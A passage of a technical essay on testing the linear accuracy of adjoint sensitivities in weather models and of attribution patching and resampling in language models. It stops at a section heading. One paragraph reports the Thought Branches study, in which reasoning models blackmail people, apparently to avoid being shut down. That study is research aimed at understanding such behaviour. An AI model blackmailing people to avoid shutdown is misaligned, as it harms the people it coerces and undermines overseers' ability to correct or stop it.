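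This identity shows only that the adjoint is the transpose of the tangent linear model. Suppose a programmer differentiates u₂² as u₂ instead of 2u₂, then transposes the result correctly. Both products equal 44, so the adjoint passes, but it gives the sensitivity of J to a₁ as +1 when the true value is −2. The ratio test reveals the mistake because the ratio tends to −2 instead of 1. Chrust also warns that a perfect adjoint can belong to an imperfect tangent linear model.

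Errico lists common errors such as forgetting to reset an adjoint variable to zero and using slightly different control runs for the tangent linear model and the adjoint. He found the tests sensitive enough to reveal even very minor errors. Going through the code to fix them often turns up errors in the forecast model too.

Network software does the transposing automatically, so the inner-product check should rarely fail there. The ratio test is still worth running, because a researcher can easily take the gradient at the wrong activation or accidentally cut part of the network off from the backward pass. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) includes a test of this kind, which compares the response predicted by a weather network's Jacobian with the network's actual response for perturbations of several sizes. The two stay reasonably close when the perturbation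 is small. The test is fairly lenient because it averages the response over an area, so local errors of opposite sign can cancel.

### Perturbations of realistic size

Errico's humidity experiment shows that a correct derivative can predict fairly well the effect of a change that is far from infinitesimal. Mean vorticity in the control run was 8.39 × 10⁻⁵ per second. For humidity changes that followed the sign of the sensitivity, the gradient predicted an increase (ΔJ) of 1.21 × 10⁻⁵. The full nonlinear run gave an increase of 1.04 × 10⁻⁵, about an eighth of the control value, so the estimate was about a sixth too high.

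Errico then tried two more perturbations in the same area. One reversed all the signs, and the other added the same amount of moisture everywhere. Both linear estimates came within 2% of the nonlinear results. He called this accuracy remarkable because moisture affects the wind mainly through highly nonlinear heating processes. He also warned that the accuracy could be very different for perturbations of other shapes and sizes.

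The result for uniform moistening is the more surprising, because its effects largely cancel. When positive and negative contributions nearly balance, a small error in either can become large relative to the total. *Tracking down the ENSO delayed oscillator with an adjoint OGCM* found this problem in an ocean model. The study traced the sea surface temperature of the eastern equatorial Pacific at the end of 1987 back to winds as much as a year earlier. To check the adjoint, it ran the full model with eight-day storms of 0.01 and 0.05 newtons per square metre of wind stress, in both directions. The adjoint's estimates were poor for storms in July and August. These storms sent waves of both signs across the ocean, so the final temperature change was a sum of positive and negative patches that depended on fine details.

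At short lead times, the adjoint estimate matched the nonlinear runs less well for stronger storms than for weaker ones, but at long lead times it matched both about equally well. The study concludes that the sensitivities are mostly right to within a factor of 2, even at a lead time of a year. That is accurate enough to identify which winds mattered, but not to predict how much the temperature would change.

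Repeating a perturbation at several sizes also helps explain a large response. Lloveras (2023) used an adjoint to construct perturbations that would disrupt a cyclone forecast. Perturbations as large as today's typical errors in the starting state considerably changed the cyclone's intensity and location. Runs with perturbations a tenth and a hundredth as large showed that nonlinear dynamics played an important part in the change of location caused by the full-size perturbations.

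### Opposite perturbations

If a model is linear, reversing a perturbation reverses its effect exactly. Gilmour, Smith and Buizza (2001), in *Linear Regime Duration*, turned this into a test. They started one forecast from the analysis plus a perturbation and another from the analysis minus the same perturbation, and compared both with the control run. Let δ⁺ and δ⁻ be the two forecasts' differences from the control run at some later time. The relative nonlinearity is

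Θ = ‖δ⁺ + δ⁻‖ / ½(‖δ⁺‖ + ‖δ⁻‖)

where the double bars are a norm, such as the root-mean-square difference over a region. If the two differences are mirror images, they add up to zero and Θ = 0. If reversing the perturbation makes no difference to its effect, Θ = 2.

This twin test doesn't need a tangent linear model, which was an advantage at ECMWF because its tangent linear model had a coarser grid than the forecast model and left out processes such as convection and radiation. Comparing the two models would have mixed the effects of those differences with true nonlinearity. The twins also required no extra computation, because ECMWF already ran them every day in its ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states used to estimate how uncertain the forecast is.

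An ensemble of a few dozen forecasts can't sample every possible error in a state of some ten million numbers. ECMWF therefore used perturbations that grow quickly, the singular vectors of the tangent linear model. Write M for the whole chain of Jacobians M_N … M₁. A small perturbation a′ ends up with a squared size of

‖Ma′‖² = a′ᵀMᵀMa′

The leading singular vector is the perturbation of length 1 that grows most under M. It is the leading eigenvector of MᵀM, and the square root of its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows. Each further singular vector is the perturbation that grows most among those at right angles to all the earlier ones.

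In the two-step model, the product of the Jacobians is

```
M = M₂M₁ = | 4  5 |
           | 6  6 |
```

and the leading singular vector is (0.68, 0.73), which grows 10.6-fold. The perturbation at right angles to it shrinks to 0.57 of its original size. A weather centre can't write out MᵀM, but it can multiply the matrix by one perturbation at a time with a tangent linear run forward and an adjoint run back. An adjoint sensitivity belongs to a particular J, whereas singular vectors depend on the norms at the start and end. ECMWF's, as Buizza (2022), in *Perturbations in the ECMWF ensemble*, describes them, have the fastest growth in total energy over two days.

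This way of choosing perturbations assumes that they evolve almost linearly over those two days. If they don't, other perturbations may grow faster. Gilmour and colleagues tested the assumption on 87 ECMWF ensembles from two winters and a summer, each with 25 pairs of twins. They also tested it on 25 ensembles of five pairs each from the American forecasting centre NCEP, which instead made its perturbations by taking the difference between two forecasts, shrinking it to a standard size and adding it to the next analysis.

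At 48 hours, Θ for the European ensembles averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.42 to 1.08. For the American ensembles, Θ already averaged 0.47 at 24 hours, the period over which their method assumes linear growth. Gilmour and colleagues concluded that the linear regime often lasted less than a day and never lasted two days.

Most of the asymmetry was in the twins' pattern rather than their size. At 48 hours, the sizes of the European twins differed on average by less than 5% of their sum. In one forecast the researchers mapped, the strongest nonlinearity tended to lie near low-pressure systems. At some grid points, both members of a pair had moved to the same side of the control run, which gives a local Θ of 2.

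ECMWF could make the singular vectors more consistent with their definition by maximising growth over 24 hours instead of 48. In seven test cases, this reduced Θ at the end of the period from about 0.70 to 0.55, which Gilmour and colleagues still thought too large to call the method consistent. The forecasts scored almost identically with either set of singular vectors, so an ensemble can evidently be useful even if its perturbations don't behave as the theory assumes.

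### Why estimates of the linear regime disagree

Forecasters had commonly put the limit of the linear estimate at two or three days. *Optimal perturbation time evolution and sensitivity of ensemble prediction to perturbation amplitude* (Buizza, 1995) gave an estimate of 2 to 2.5 days, based on twin singular-vector perturbations in an ECMWF model. Buizza later co-wrote the 2001 paper. Errico estimated up to three days for large weather systems when only dry processes matter, and much less when rain is important.

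Perturbation size explains some of the spread among such estimates. Gilmour and colleagues illustrate this with a model fitted to a laboratory experiment on a heated, rotating tank of fluid. After five time steps, Θ was below 0.2 for more than 80% of starting states, compared with less than 10% when the perturbations were ten times larger. But size can't be the main reason for the disagreement with Buizza's result, because both studies used perturbations about as large as the likely errors in the analysis.

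They used different criteria. Buizza correlated one twin's pattern with the mirror image of the other's, and counted nonlinearity as important once the correlation ρ fell below 0.7. For twins of equal size,

Θ = √(2(1 − ρ))

so his limit of 0.7 corresponds to Θ = 0.77. At 48 hours, the European twins in the later study had a mean correlation of about 0.75. By the 1995 criterion they would still have counted as linear. A correlation of 0.9 sounds close to perfect, but it corresponds to Θ = 0.45. The correlation also ignores size, and remains at 1 if one twin grows and the other shrinks without either changing its pattern.

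The measured linearity also depends on the norm and the model. Gilmour and colleagues tried several norms and got the most linear results with the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a smooth field in the middle of the atmosphere, and the least linear with total energy. Their main figures use the 500 hPa height, the most favourable of these norms. In the one case they examined, a finer grid made the perturbations more nonlinear. Buizza's model had a coarser grid, which may have lengthened his estimate.

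Reynolds and Rosmond (2003), in *Nonlinear growth of singular‐vector‐based perturbations*, reconciled much of this by examining small and large scales separately. They ran twins in a global model and found significant nonlinearity by 12 hours. Small features became nonlinear very quickly, while features the size of weather systems could stay largely linear for three days. A slight shift in position between the twins could produce a large Θ even when their patterns looked alike.

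They then tested whether the linear method could still be used to correct forecast errors. They used singular vectors to find a change to the starting state that should correct an error, and ran the full nonlinear model with that change. Even at 72 hours, the corrections were similar to the linear predictions. When the two differed significantly, the nonlinear correction was usually better. Θ was a poor predictor of which corrections would fail when computed from the whole perturbation, but a reasonable one when restricted to large scales or to the patterns that the singular vectors describe.

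The linear regime therefore has no single duration, even for a given model and perturbation. The analyst needs to know whether the linear estimate holds for the quantity of interest, which in a network means computing Θ for J itself. A patch may push later activations far from mirror symmetry in ways that hardly affect J, and a Θ based on all those activations would then make the linear estimate of J look less reliable than it is.

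### What a large or small Θ means

Two simple functions show how to interpret the statistic. Both have slope 1 at the control value a = 0, so the linear estimate of the response equals the perturbation.

| | a + 0.25a², with a = ±1 | tanh(a), with a = ±3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate | ±1 | ±3 |
| Response to +a | 1.25 | 0.995 |
| Response to −a | −0.75 | −0.995 |
| Θ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Error of the linear estimate | 0.25 | 2.005 |
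| Response to half of +a | 0.56 | 0.905 |

For the quadratic function, the responses add up to 0.5 and their average size is 1, so Θ = 0.5. Each linear estimate is off by only 0.25, because Θ compares one twin with the mirror image of the other (here, 1.25 with 0.75), and the linear estimate of 1 lies halfway between them.

More generally, this relation sets a lower limit on the average error of any linear prediction. Let L be the prediction for the positive twin and −L the prediction for the negative one. The errors are then δ⁺ − L and δ⁻ + L, and their sum is δ⁺ + δ⁻ for any L. By the triangle inequality, the average size of the errors is at least half of ‖δ⁺ + δ⁻‖, which equals Θ/2 times the average size of the responses. Gilmour and colleagues describe Θ = 0.70 as an error of 70% in assuming linearity. For a tangent linear forecast, this value means that the average error is at least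 35% of the average response size.

A small Θ puts no upper limit on the error of the linear estimate. Because tanh levels off symmetrically, perturbations of 3 and −3 from zero produce equal and opposite responses, so Θ is zero even though the linear estimate is three times too large. Θ can therefore rule out linearity but cannot establish it. Gilmour and colleagues note this problem in a footnote, using a pure cubic as their example. Changing the size of the perturbation would reveal the problem with tanh. If the response were linear, halving the perturbation would halve it, but halving a from 3 to 1.5 lowers tanh(a) only from 0.995 to 0.905.

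Errico's storm experiment includes a twin test, because one extra run reversed all the humidity changes. In units of 10⁻⁵ per second, the original perturbation changed J by 1.04, and the reversed one changed it by −1.21, give or take 2%, so Θ is about 0.15. We can also split the response into a part that changes sign with the perturbation, about ±1.125, and a part that stays the same, about −0.085. The part that changes sign is about 0.085 smaller in magnitude than the linear estimate of ±1.21.

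The two discrepancies add up to the 17% error in the original run but cancel in the reversed run, which makes the estimate look almost perfect there. Some of that accuracy was probably luck, and a single accurate run is weak evidence for linearity. The calculation is approximate because Errico did not let the humidity fall below zero, so the two perturbations may not have been exact opposites.

### How well the estimates hold in networks

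For networks, most of the evidence compares the linear estimate directly with an actual patch. The largest set of such comparisons comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, who tested language models from five families. The accuracy depended strongly on what they patched:

| Patched component | Models | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B | 4–7% |
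| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 4–6% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, GPT-2 | 33–35% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% |
| Whole residual stream | Pythia-410M, GPT-2 | 42–45% |

A patch made before the activation function, unlike one made after it, has to pass through that nonlinearity. The linear estimate does badly on patches to the whole stream or a whole layer, probably because they replace so much at once.

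The low median errors for attention heads mostly reflect heads with little effect, whereas researchers care about the few with a large one. Zhang and Wang therefore also report the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. This error ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. For Gemma-2-2B, which had a median error of 7% over all heads, it was 52% on factual prompts. The two figures have different denominators, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

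In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated tokens has the seventh-largest true effect on completing the sentence about John, Mary and the bag. Attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so anyone who patched only the top 20 candidates would have missed it.

Results for one model may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied both kinds of patching to two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.10 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In π0.5, instruction changes involving directions had the largest positive estimated effect of any type of change, but actual patching gave a negative effect.

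Even when the rank correlation is nearly perfect, predictions of an effect's direction can be wrong. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) compared derivatives with full-size patches in a language model and found rank correlations of 0.99 on mathematics prompts and 0.93 on health prompts. A rule for predicting the direction of the effect was right in 19 of 20 mathematics cases but only 54 of 62 health cases, an error rate of about one in eight for health. These counts are exploratory because the decision to score directions came after other results were in.

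*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* identifies another error that does not show up in rankings. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so the estimates are all shifted in one direction, which leaves their order unchanged. When the researchers removed the shift, the average error fell substantially, but the share of the true top ten components that the method found hardly changed, because it was already close to 100%.

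### Testing size and sign in a network

There seems to be no published study that runs the twin test on a language model's activations. The closest substitute is a reliability score from Zhang and Wang, which they calculate from second derivatives at the unpatched activation:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|estimate|)

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. If we ignore third and higher derivatives, the responses to +δ and −δ add up to δᵀHδ. If the curvature term is also smaller in size than the linear estimate, the average size of the two responses equals that of the linear estimate, and the score is half of Θ.

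On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. This test is a reasonable way to decide which components to check, but it cannot replace checking them. It also fails for functions like tanh, whose second derivative at zero is zero.

Zhang and Wang measured the curvature at the beginning, middle and end of each patch, which gives some evidence of how it changes with patch size. In GPT-2, it changed fastest for patches in the first layer and slowest for those in the last, where the typical rate was several hundred times smaller. The number of layers after the patch thus had an effect like that of forecast length. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend, so this may not be a general rule.

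Varying both size and sign takes few forward passes, because a sample of components is enough. Let a be the clean activation and r its replacement. The meteorological tests translate into the following procedure:

1. Run everything in 32-bit arithmetic. For a few components, change the activation to a + λ(r − a) with λ = 0.1 and then 0.01, and confirm that the ratio of actual to estimated effect approaches 1.
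2. Sort the components by the absolute size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight from each.
3. Patch each of these 64 components with λ = 0.5, 1 and −1.
4. Compare the effect at λ = 1 with the estimate, check that the effect at λ = 0.5 is about half as large, and calculate Θ from the effects at 1 and −1.
5. For each group, report the average absolute error relative to the average absolute effect, the average signed error and the share of correct signs, along with the overall rank correlation.

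Not counting the first step, this takes 192 forward passes per prompt, compared with about 120,000 for the exhaustive patching in Nanda's GPT-2 XL example.

The even sampling in step 2 follows *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, which used eight groups. In that paper, samples of 32 or 64 components were about as useful as samples of 128. Simple random sampling worked about as well as even sampling on Gemma-2-9B, but choosing only the components with the largest estimates did not. Using the typical error of those components to correct the rest raised the average error in eight of nine settings and almost doubled it in one. Researchers who patch only their top candidates therefore learn little about the accuracy of the other estimates.

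Reversing the sign of a perturbation is harder to justify for a network than for the atmosphere. An error in a weather analysis could go either way, so adding or subtracting the perturbation gives a plausible starting state. A patch moves the clean activation a towards the replacement r. Reversing that change gives 2a − r, a value the network may never produce. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0 on the clean prompt and 5 on the other, the reversed patch would set its output to −5, but a ReLU cannot output a negative value. For such neurons, a researcher can reverse the change before the activation function or vary only the size of the change.

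Where reversal is possible, it mainly helps diagnose an error that step 4 has already revealed. If the estimate is wrong at λ = 1, a large Θ suggests curvature around the clean activation, which second derivatives can help correct. If Θ is small and the effect at λ = 0.5 is nearly as large as at λ = 1, the response has probably levelled off, as in a saturated attention head, and second derivatives at the clean activation will help much less.

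The sample also can't rule out large effects among components with small estimates. Of the 64 components in step 2, 56 come from outside the top group. Even if none of those 56 has a large effect, as many as 5% of the lower-ranked components could still have one, at the 95% confidence level. In a model with 10,000 candidate neurons, that would be more than 400 neurons.

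## Long forecasts and long generations

Errico explains that instabilities in the atmosphere make perturbations grow, so one that is small enough for a linear estimate at the start of a forecast may not stay small enough. The length of the forecast therefore matters as much as the perturbation's initial size.

### How growth ends the linear regime

Suppose a perturbation of initial size ε grows exponentially at a rate λ, so that its size after a time t is εe^(λt). The tangent linear model leaves out terms that depend on the square of the perturbation and on higher powers. Relative to the linear term, the squared term is proportional to the perturbation's size, so the percentage error of the estimate grows as fast as the perturbation does. Let L be the size at which this error becomes unacceptable. The perturbation reaches L after a time

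T ≈ (1/λ) ln(L/ε)

If an initial temperature error of 0.5 K doubles every 40 hours and the linear estimate fails at 2 K, then λ = ln 2/40 ≈ 0.0173 per hour and T = 1.386/0.0173 ≈ 80 hours, the time the error takes to double twice. An initial error of 0.25 K has to double three times, which takes 120 hours. Each further halving adds 40 hours. To extend the linear regime to ten days, forecasters would have to reduce the initial error to about 0.03 K, a sixteenth of its original size.

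Even this is too optimistic for very small errors, because the growth rate isn't constant. *Insights into atmospheric predictability through global convection-permitting model simulations* puts the limit of predictability at around two to three weeks, however small the initial error. With a constant growth rate there would be no such limit.

The 40-hour doubling time comes from Hohenegger and Schär (2008), *Atmospheric predictability at synoptic versus cloud-resolving scales*. They compared ECMWF ensemble forecasts on a grid of about 80 km with forecasts on a 2.2 km grid, which can represent individual storm clouds.

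| | 80 km grid | 2.2 km grid |
|---|---|---|
| Error doubling time | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| Time scale of the linear regime | 54 hours | 1.5 hours |

Errors grew ten times faster in the fine model than in the coarse one, but the fine model's linear regime was 36 times shorter. Faster growth alone would have shortened it only to 5.4 hours. According to the formula, perturbations could grow about 2.5-fold in the coarse model before the linear estimate failed, but only 1.3-fold in the fine model, where they were close to the limit from the start.

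At cloud scale, the linear approximation holds only for a short time. Stappers and Barkmeijer (2012) regard this as a major concern as forecast models move to finer resolution. In *Optimal linearization trajectories for tangent linear models*, they propose extending that time by recomputing the derivative around a different trajectory.

### The gradient of a long-run average

Climate is steadier than weather, so one might expect the gradient of a long-run average to behave better than that of a single day's forecast. Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, found the opposite. They used the Lorenz system, three equations that describe a fluid heated from below in a very simplified way:

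dx/dt = −10x + 10y
dy/dt = −xz + rx − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here r is proportional to the temperature difference between the bottom and the top, and z is related to the heat flow. Their J was the average of z over a run. In runs of about 100 irregular cycles, J rose almost linearly with r, with a slope of about 0.96, whatever the starting point. The exact gradient of the same average, computed with an adjoint, was of the order of 10¹⁰⁰.

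The gradient grew as e^(λt), where t is the length of the run. For r between 25 and 30, the fitted λ was 0.93, which agrees with the system's Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small perturbations grow. For r below 20, the system is not chaotic, and the fitted λ was almost zero.

The slope of 0.96 and the enormous gradient are both correct. On a fine enough scale, the graph of J against r is covered in tiny bumps, because a slight change in r eventually sends the system along a completely different path. Longer runs make the bumps lower but also pack them closer together, so their sides get steeper. A simple function with the same property is

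f(r) = 0.96r + 0.001 sin(10⁶r)

This function stays within 0.001 of a straight line, and raising r by 1 increases it by 0.96, give or take 0.002. But its derivative swings between about −999 and 1,001. The derivative correctly predicts the effect of changing r by much less than a millionth, but someone studying climate wants to know what happens when r changes by 1.

Shorter runs avoid the huge gradients but may end before the system has fully responded. Lea and colleagues cite a 1986 study that applied an adjoint to ten days of a global atmospheric model and found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the air near the surface by 0.12 K. Models that also let the sea surface warm, which takes much longer than ten days, gave 1.5 to 4.5 K.

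Lea and colleagues found a workable compromise for the Lorenz system. They split the long run into 299 segments of about one cycle each and averaged the segments' gradients. The average was mostly within about 10% of the true slope and took no more computation than the single useless gradient over the whole run. Much shorter segments gave estimates that were too low, and somewhat longer ones gave more scattered estimates. Lea and colleagues doubted that the method would be reliable for a full climate model, where several chaotic processes run at different speeds and one segment length may not suit them all. *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic ocean circulation model* found the same contrast in a more realistic setting. When the winds were strong enough to make the ocean chaotic, sensitivities estimated from perturbed runs still converged as the runs got longer, but the adjoint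 diverged.

### Observation impacts at different forecast lengths

Weather centres often calculate observation impact for 24-hour forecasts. In *Evaluation of adjoint-based observation impacts as a function of forecast length*, Privé, Errico and colleagues tested how much the choice of forecast length matters. They used a detailed run of one model in place of the real atmosphere, so they knew the true state. They generated artificial observations from this run and fed them to a NASA forecasting system for two simulated months. To find the actual impact of each batch of observations, they compared the errors of two forecasts, one started just after the system had used the batch and one started six hours earlier.

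The adjoint estimate captured about 90% of this impact for 6-hour forecasts and 64% for 48-hour forecasts. But Privé and colleagues expect the estimate to grow without limit in longer forecasts, while the actual impact must fall to zero once the forecast has lost all skill.

The forecast length also affected which observations looked useful. Roughly 30–40% of the observations that most helped the 48-hour forecast had harmed the 6-hour forecast. Outside the tropics, the impact of many types of observation kept growing up to 48 hours. In the tropics, the impact of most types peaked earlier because convection quickly destroys the information that observations add. These results are adjoint estimates, so linearization errors may explain some of the changes from harmful to helpful.

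Very short forecasts are harder to check reliably because, in practice, a weather centre has to compare its forecasts with its own later analyses, which share some of the forecasts' errors. In the simulation, this inflated the adjoint estimates by about 20–30%, and the effect was smaller for longer forecasts. A 24-hour forecast is a compromise, since the reference is poor for short forecasts and the linear estimate is poor for long ones.

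### Growth through the layers of a network

In a language model, both the layers and the generated tokens can be treated as time steps. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that growth rates defined over unlimited time don't apply to a forward pass, which has only 6 to about 100 layers. Only the growth over the layers after a patch matters.

Perturbations also don't necessarily grow from layer to layer. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact layer Jacobians for three language models on 1,000 text samples. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, only 17–30% of each Jacobian's modes were expanding.

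They then multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers together and calculated the product's effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry most of a perturbation's effect. It was about 7 out of a possible 4,096, compared with 436 for the last layer alone. Most of this narrowing comes from training. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the product across all layers was about 326 before training and 42 after.

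A low effective rank means that perturbations grow by very different amounts in different directions, so those along a few directions may still grow a lot. These directions are the network's counterpart to the singular vectors that ECMWF uses to perturb its forecasts. An early patch along one of them may grow too large for the linear approximation to hold, while an equally large patch in another direction shrinks.

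Other measurements are mixed. *Transformer Dynamics (2025)* reports that when researchers perturbed the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, it quickly returned close to its original path, though they measured this in a space of far fewer dimensions, which could hide some of the difference. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models (2025)* found that perturbations mostly shrank in shallow layers and grew in deeper ones. Farid found that training the Pythia models makes each layer stretch perturbations more, but also makes consecutive layers less likely to stretch the same directions, which should limit the total growth. It therefore seems unsafe to judge a gradient estimate by the number of layers after the patch.

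### Gradients through long computations

Generated text, like a forecast, can run for thousands of steps. Machine-learning researchers had already run into trouble with gradients through such long computations. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) credit climate modellers, including Lea and colleagues, with first discussing the problem. Metz's group wanted gradients for training rather than attribution, but both uses involve the same product of Jacobians, with one factor per step.

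One experiment differentiated through a simulation of a walking robot. Over a few steps, the loss changed smoothly with the parameters of the robot's controller, but over more steps it became jagged. Averaging over random seeds made the loss much smoother, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging N gradients reduces the typical error only by a factor of √N, so the number of samples needed soon becomes impractical.

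Metz and colleagues found that it can be better to ignore the derivatives, try slightly different parameters and compare the losses. This is the perturbed-run method that adjoints were supposed to replace, and it still works poorly when there are many parameters.

Text generation adds another difficulty because each token is a discrete choice. The model computes logits, the sampler draws one token at random, and the model runs again with that token added to its input. If the random draws stay the same, a tiny change to an activation almost always leaves every token unchanged. Occasionally it changes one, and the rest of the text may then be completely different. If J depends only on the finished text, such as whether the answer is correct, its derivative is therefore zero except where J jumps, and there it doesn't exist.

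The expected value of J over many samples does change smoothly. Suppose the next token is either "Wait", with probability p = 0.3, or "So", and that the model goes on to reach the correct answer 80% of the time after "Wait" and 40% of the time after "So". The expected accuracy is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. If d is the logit for "Wait" minus the logit for "So", the derivative of the expected accuracy with respect to d is

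p(1 − p)(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.084

A forward pass gives p, and a backward pass shows how d depends on each activation, but neither gives the 80% or the 40%. To estimate those, a researcher has to let the model finish the text many times after each token.

### Attribution by resampling

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for whole sentences. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before answering, on ten difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence, they compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept it with those from continuations where the model wrote something different in its place. They measured the sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers. An average chain of thought had 144 sentences, so analysing every sentence in one would take about 14,400 continuations.

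Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than sentences in which it calculated. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranked calculations highest. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that earlier sentences may already have determined which calculations the model would do.

Replacing a sentence may not remove its content, because the model can write the same thing again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the content stayed out of the text. They applied this to scenarios in which reasoning models resort to blackmail, apparently to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to eliminate, and eliminating them hardly changed the outcome (KL divergence of about 0.001–0.003). Sentences in which the model planned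 the blackmail had more influence.

They also compared ways of inserting a new thought, such as a doubt, into the text. Handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point reduced the blackmail rate by up to 100%. As with activation patching, the result depends on whether the model would normally produce the replacement.

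*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) extends resampling to AI agents that take several actions in a row. Suppose an agent looks up an order, wrongly decides to refund it, and then issues the refund, and that it makes this mistake half the time. Resampling from the decision onward prevents the refund in half of the new runs, but so does resampling from the harmless lookup, because the agent then makes the decision again too. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome, which here is the decision. This rule identified the right step in a simulated process with a known cause, but Shah reports no such test on real agents.

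Resampling can also miss steps that the model used. *Legibility is Not Interpretability (2026)* gives the example of a model that can evaluate a logical expression correctly from any point in its reasoning. No step is then necessary, so resampling assigns no importance to any of them.

### What gradients can measure in a fixed text

Once the text exists, a researcher can run all of it through the model in a single forward pass. This pass involves no sampling, so every logit has an ordinary derivative with respect to every earlier activation that feeds into it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations (2026)* used such gradients to measure how strongly each reasoning step influences later ones, then used those measurements to pick out a core set of steps. Three versions of the gradient gave similar results, and all did better than a token-based method and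 a random baseline.

A sentence's influence within a fixed text differs from its influence on what the model goes on to write. Bogdan and colleagues also measured influence within a fixed text, by blocking attention to one sentence at a time and recording how the predictions for later sentences changed. The average rank correlation with the resampling results was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation is low partly because of sampling noise and partly because resampling lets the sentences in between change, which adds indirect effects. They did not test gradients, but gradients in a fixed text leave out the same indirect effects.

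The two methods can be combined at a point where the text could have continued differently. In the example with "Wait" and "So", suppose attribution patching estimates that a patch to one attention head would raise d by 0.5. Multiplying by 0.084 gives an estimated gain in accuracy of 0.042, close to the 0.046 obtained by recalculating p. This estimate covers only the patch's effect on that choice. If the patch also affects later token choices, each needs its own gradient and set of continuations.

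## Thresholds, saturation and cancelling paths

A gradient estimate can also fail within a single time step or layer, before perturbations have grown, even when the derivative is exact. This can happen when the perturbation switches a process on or off, when the response is flat at the control run but steep further away, or when large effects of opposite sign nearly cancel.

### Rain that switches on

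Errico describes a simple rain scheme that has no effect until the humidity in a grid box exceeds saturation. The rain has no derivative with respect to humidity exactly at saturation, but a computed humidity almost never equals that value, so the derivative exists along nearly every control run. Errico concludes that a model with such conditionals can still have a correct adjoint, but that the adjoint is less useful because a finite perturbation can start or stop the rain, and the derivative doesn't capture that change.

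A small moisture budget shows how large the error can be. Suppose a kilogram of air gains 1 gram of vapour every hour, and once it holds at least 10 grams, rain also removes 0.8 grams an hour. The model checks the threshold at the start of each hour, and J is the moisture after 12 hours. If the air starts with 4.5 grams, it passes the threshold after six hours, rain falls for the remaining six, and J is 11.7 grams. A slightly wetter start doesn't change when the rain begins, so the derivative of J is 1. But if the air starts with 5.5 grams, the rain begins an hour earlier and J is 11.9 grams, a rise of 0.2 instead of the 1 gram that the gradient predicts.

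The plot of J against the starting moisture is a sawtooth. J climbs with a slope of 1 and drops by 0.8 whenever the rain begins one step earlier. Shorter time steps make the teeth smaller but leave the slope between the drops at 1, so refining the time step doesn't improve the derivative.

Meteorologists have disagreed about what to do. In 1993, X. Zou, I. M. Navon and J. G. Sela included moist threshold processes in a data assimilation system and left each switch where the control run had put it. In the example, this gives the slope of 1. In 1996, Qin Xu proposed a generalized adjoint that also differentiates the switch. Xu (2005) explains in *Local Nonlinearity and Linearization of On-Off Switches* that this adds delta functions, or instantaneous pulses, to the equation for the perturbation. In the example, each extra gram at the start makes the rain begin an hour earlier, which removes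 another 0.8 grams. The pulse is therefore −0.8, and the corrected slope is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

The disagreement matters for data assimilation because the search for the best starting state follows the gradient downhill. Zhang, Zou and colleagues warn in *Use of Differentiable and Nondifferentiable Optimization Algorithms for Variational Data Assimilation* that ordinary search algorithms may run into difficulty when switches make the misfit discontinuous. *Zigzag Oscillations in Variational Data Assimilation with Physical “On–Off” Processes* found a sawtooth like the one above in an idealized model, severe enough to make the search fail. Its remedy extends an interpolation method by Xu. In the moisture example, letting the rain start at the moment the air reaches 10 grams, even partway through an hour, would be enough to remove the teeth and make the slope 0.2 everywhere.

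Errico also mentions following every combination of switches, which is impractical in a model with so many variables, and replacing the switches with smooth functions. Smoothing can be justified physically because a rain scheme describes the average behaviour of a large volume of air. The grid boxes in Errico's storm model were about 120 km wide, and real air would not become saturated everywhere in a box that size at once.

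In *An examination of the accuracy of the linearization of a mesoscale model* (1999), Errico and K. Raeder studied how much the switches matter in a realistic forecast. They compared linear and nonlinear runs for growing perturbations that were already sizeable at the start. For the convection schemes, they estimated the Jacobians by making small changes to the inputs, then screened out unsuitable values. The linear model often worked well even where moist processes had a large effect, especially if the large-scale flow also had a strong influence, but it could do badly where convection dominated.

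Errico and Raeder thought the results were encouraging for winter cyclones outside the tropics, but that some linear estimates in the tropics, or over continents in summer, might be good only for qualitative conclusions. They recommended comparing such a model in detail with nonlinear runs before using it at all, so they did not think either the switches or the good results established how reliable linear estimates are in general.

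### Rectified neurons and expert routing

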